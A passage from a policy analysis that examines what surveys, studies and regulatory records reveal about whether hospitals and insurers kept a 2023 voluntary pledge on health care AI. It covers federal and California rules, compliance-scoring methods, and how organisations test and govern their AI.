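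Nonalgorithmic warns that once HTI-1's risk management requirement ends, no federal rule will require monitoring of how a predictive tool performs after a hospital installs it. The essay therefore advises hospitals to record how often staff override an alert or reverse an output, and how long each review takes. The signatories promised to monitor the frontier models they use, so their records would also be evidence that they kept that promise.

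For third-party tools, which HTI-1 generally did not cover, none of this is new. Hospitals already had to negotiate for that information.

### Binding rules on the same subjects

California's AB 3030, which took effect on 1 January 2025, largely overlaps with the pledge's promise to label unreviewed AI content. It applies to messages about a patient's clinical information and also requires the notice to explain how to reach a human. At least five signatories run hospitals in California: John Muir Health, Keck Medicine, UC Davis Health, UC San Diego Health and Cedars-Sinai. These hospitals are now legally required to disclose unreviewed AI content in their clinical messages. At Geisinger in Pennsylvania, disclosure still depends on the pledge unless another law applies. HTI-5 does not affect AB 3030, which is a state law governing messages to patients rather than certified software.

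California law may also cover a subject the pledge avoided. In an early 2025 advisory, which he summarised in his letter, Bonta warned that insurers could break existing state law by using AI to deny claims in a way that overrides doctors' views about necessary treatment. Sending patients AI-drafted messages with false or misleading content could also be unlawful, and the advisory made no exception for labelled messages.

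The federal nondiscrimination rule, which implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, was still a proposal when HHS mentioned it in the December 2023 fact sheet. HHS finalised it in 2024. It requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The duty falls on the provider, whoever made the tool. In October 2026, ONC still cited the rule as one of the safeguards that made model cards unnecessary.

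That argument is awkward because the model card was one of the easier ways for a hospital to learn a tool's inputs. Bonta told ONC that removing it would make Section 1557 much harder to comply with. Removing it might also weaken the rule in practice, because a hospital that asks its vendor about inputs and gets no answer could argue that it has made a reasonable effort. FDA review, the other safeguard ONC named, does not cover many of the decision support tools built into record software.

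Section 1557 is also narrower than FAVES. A sepsis alert that misses half of the cases in every group may not raise a discrimination issue, but it would be hard to call it valid or safe.

### Insurers and prior authorization

In June 2025, large insurers, alongside HHS, made the prior authorization promises that the National Health Law Program criticised. Unlike the AI pledge, these promises had target dates.

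Medicare is testing AI in prior authorization through WISeR, a six-state pilot that relies on contracts with vendors. Nonalgorithmic describes records, obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation through a lawsuit, which show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. Medicare did not announce the demands, but it had the authority to make them and kept records. The 2023 pledge provides for neither enforcement authority nor record-keeping. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human clinicians reviewed the rest.

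## What studies, surveys and case reports show about compliance

A web search found no audit of the organisations that signed the pledge. Some hospitals may have audited their own AI without publishing the results, but no outsider appears to have compared what the signatories promised with what they did, so the available evidence is indirect.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched a certification in the responsible use of AI, the nearest thing to outside verification so far. HIT Consultant (2026) describes it as the first such programme built specifically for American health care organisations. Its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, safety monitoring, and transparency and training, and so overlap with much of the pledge. A signatory that earned the certificate would have shown its practices to an outside body, which the pledge never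 required. But the programme is voluntary and began two and a half years after the signing, so certification is little evidence of what a hospital did in 2024.

### How researchers scored the AI companies

The best template for an audit of the health care commitments is the study by Wang and colleagues, in which the AI companies scored an average of 53% for compliance with their own White House commitments.

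Each indicator is an excerpt from the commitments, such as the promise to include AI systems in a company's existing rewards for people who report security flaws. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and backed each score with a source and a quotation. They ignored leaks and press reports. The two agreed on 363 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half, though the team calls the 76% substantial agreement. The team blames much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

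The companies scored lowest on showing that they protect model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16 companies. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, because Palantir has a zero in the text but full marks in a table.) A zero is especially hard to interpret on this commitment, because publishing detailed descriptions of defences may help attackers. The researchers acknowledge this, and also note that a company may not be free to publish information it has shared with a government or another company.

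High scores can be misleading too. The average for watermarking was 92%, largely because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Among the eight companies that make them, the average was 84%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but they had commercial reasons to do that anyway.

The study also cannot show that the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because the researchers did not score what the companies did before signing. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. The researchers suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

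### Applying the method to the health care pledge

A researcher could score the 30 health care signatories known by name in the same way. Several promises are easy to turn into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the organisation keeps a list of the applications that use frontier models, whether it has defined who may approve them, and whether it expects the people who use them to take training.

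If the signatories were scored on public documents, the results would probably be poor and not very informative. The signatories did not promise to publish their records, so the scores would mostly rank them by how much they publish. University hospitals would have an advantage because their staff write papers, while a regional insurer with equally careful procedures might score close to zero.

The disclosure question would also have the same problem as watermarking, because an insurer that sends no AI-written messages would pass without having done anything. The scorer would need a "not applicable" category. Phrases such as "where feasible" would make it hard for two scorers to agree.

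It would be better to ask the signatories directly. Wang and colleagues describe how the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for *MIT Technology Review*, asked the first seven AI companies how they had addressed each of their own commitments, and six replied. Researchers could write to the health care signatories and request a redacted list of applications and the date of each relevant policy. The dates would matter because a policy that a hospital adopted in 2022 cannot result from a pledge it signed in December 2023.

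Signatories could also volunteer the information. Anthropic has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments alongside what it has done. Wang and colleagues praise the page but don't accept it as proof that Anthropic kept its commitments. A hospital that already had the records could produce a similar page in an afternoon.

### What hospitals report about testing predictive AI

In surveys, hospitals report practices that they have never made public. The main source is the information technology supplement to the annual survey of the American Hospital Association (AHA), which ONC helps to fund. The AHA invites the chief executive of every American hospital to take part, but the head of information technology usually fills in the form.

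*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares hospitals' answers from 2023 and 2024. The percentages below are shares of the hospitals that used predictive AI with their electronic records, which were 66% of hospitals in 2023 and 71% in 2024.

| What the hospital reported | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
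| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored at least a few models after deployment | Not asked | 79% |
| Evaluated or monitored all or most models after deployment | Not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals doing any testing hardly changed, but hospitals that already tested some of their models began testing most of them, especially for bias.

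The increase between the two surveys is weak evidence that the pledge had an effect. Hospitals answered the first survey between March and August 2023, before the announcement, and the second between April and September 2024. Chang and colleagues do not separate signatories from other hospitals, and a few dozen organisations could not account for much of a national increase. ONC also published HTI-1 between the two surveys. In addition, the results concern predictive AI, which the pledge may not cover.

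Comparing signatories with the national average is also difficult because larger hospitals and those that belong to a system were more likely to report testing models on their own data. Most of the provider signatories are large health systems, so they would probably have been above average even without the pledge.

Each hospital's answers also depend on what one person knows. In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" on accuracy testing and 21% on bias testing, while only about 3% and 5%, respectively, said they had tested none of their models. About half of the hospitals did not respond. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, but weighting cannot fully rule out that hospitals with better practices were more willing to reply.

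Some press coverage used lower figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy in 2023 and 44% for bias, based on a *Health Affairs* study. Those figures probably measure testing of all or most models, since they are close to the table's numbers for that category. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* also has nearly identical results for both years.

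The abstract of the *Health Affairs* study, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, presents evaluation as a way to make sure that models meet the FAVES principles. Accuracy testing corresponds roughly to "valid" and bias testing to "fair", but neither establishes whether a model is "effective". The answers also don't show what a hospital did when a model failed, so a hospital that found serious bias in its readmission score and kept using it would count as having tested for bias.

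The results on governance are closer to what the signatories promised. Two-thirds of hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force dedicated to evaluating it, and 74% held more than one person or group accountable. Only 3% selected none of the listed options. Defined responsibility for AI was therefore common among hospitals in general by mid-2024, so a signatory that had arranged it was not unusual.

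### What is known about generative AI in hospitals

Generative AI, which writes text, is much closer to what the pledge means by frontier models, and hospitals have adopted it very quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025 and found that 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI.

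They describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, which slightly overstates the growth. The 2024 figure of 32% comes from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) and counts only tools built into the record system. The equivalent figure for 2025 is 61%, so adoption by that measure nearly doubled.

The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to appointments and drafts clinical notes. Hospitals also used AI to write patient portal messages (42%) and discharge summaries for patients (34%), and 32% had a chatbot for patients. The pledge's disclosure promise applies most clearly to the chatbots. Whether it applies to portal messages depends on how each hospital handles the drafts, which the survey did not cover.

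These figures also suggest how much work the promised application list involves. Hospitals with any AI reported an average of about nine of the 16 uses on the form. Among those with a patient chatbot, 83% got it only from sources other than their record vendor, while 77% of those using AI for portal messages relied on the record vendor alone. A hospital that made its list by asking its record vendor what was switched on would therefore catch most of the message-writing tools but miss most of the chatbots.

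Richwine and colleagues do not report whether hospitals test their generative AI tools. The 2025 questionnaire asked what share of these tools a hospital had evaluated on its own data for accuracy, for bias, and after deployment (AHA, 2025). It gave the "usefulness of generated text" as an example of accuracy, which is a rough answer to a question the pledge leaves open: what to measure when a model writes prose. No published results for these questions were found.

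Those answers are probably the best unused evidence on the pledge. The AHA sells the data, and Richwine and colleagues matched each hospital's answers to its Medicare cost report, so responses can apparently be linked to particular hospitals. A researcher with the same access could identify signatories' hospitals and compare them with hospitals of similar size and wealth that did not sign. The 2023 answers about testing predictive AI for accuracy and bias would provide a baseline from before the pledge. The comparison could not test two of the more concrete promises, because the questionnaire has no questions about whether a hospital tells patients that AI wrote something or keeps a list of its AI applications.

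### What health insurers report

Hospital surveys leave out payers. The main source on payers is a survey by insurance regulators in 16 states, which Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, summarised for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that 93 companies completed the survey, and 86 of them used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it. The survey's definition of AI was broad enough to include fairly ordinary statistical models that few people would call AI.

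The regulators collected the answers under their legal authority to examine insurers, which gives companies more reason to be accurate than an ordinary questionnaire does. As far as the summary shows, the regulators did not check the answers against the companies' records.

Of the 84 companies that answered questions about bias, 63 said they tested the outcomes of their algorithms for it and 59 said they audited their models. But only 32 used statistical methods to infer characteristics such as race, which insurers often do not have on file. Some of the others may have had good data from medical records or members, or may have tested for other kinds of bias. It is hard to see how a company could have checked for racial bias without either recorded or inferred data on race.

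The gap between principles and practice is wider on disclosure. Nearly 92% of companies said they had governance principles modelled on the NAIC's own. For prior authorization, 61% had adopted transparency practices, including telling consumers what data was used and how to appeal. Only 36% told consumers how the company collected and used their data beyond what credit reporting law requires. These low rates don't break the pledge, which covers AI-generated content rather than data or decisions, but they suggest that having principles is a weak guide to what a company tells its members.

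In the individual market, 52 insurers listed approving prior authorization requests as a use for AI, and nine listed denying them. These counts may include companies that were still planning or exploring these uses. An algorithm that approves the easy cases can still affect who gets refused, because whoever reviews the remaining requests knows that the software did not approve them.

The survey cannot show how the insurers that signed the pledge compare with the rest, because the regulators promised confidentiality and Humphreys therefore does not say which company gave which answer. The survey also covered major medical and student plans but not Medicare Advantage, where some of the most serious complaints about algorithms have arisen. Hilton (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported that regulators planned to go further in 2026 with a pilot to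 test insurers' use of AI, and that trade groups heavily criticised the pilot.

### Evidence about individual signatories

Duke Health is one of a few signatories with a more specific public record. It has an oversight system for its clinical algorithms and has extended it to frontier models, which fits the promise to define who approves each use. An organisation's account of its own oversight is good evidence that a process exists, but much weaker evidence that the process stops bad tools.

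Researchers have also studied AI-drafted messages to patients at UC San Diego Health and Duke. Such studies can show how doctors use the drafts and how patients feel about being told that AI was used. They are less useful for judging compliance, which depends on how carefully the clinician read each message before sending it and whether the patient saw a notice.

The document most critical of a signatory is an October 2024 Senate subcommittee report on how Medicare Advantage insurers deny care after a hospital stay. It covers CVS Health and two non-signatories, UnitedHealth and Humana. CVS disputed the report's account of its practices. The denials the subcommittee counted date from 2019 to 2022, before CVS signed and before insurers had much opportunity to use general-purpose models. They are relevant to whether CVS deserved trust when it signed, but they cannot show that it broke the pledge.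 Similar denials in 2024 would not necessarily have broken the pledge either, because it sets no rule for using AI to refuse coverage.
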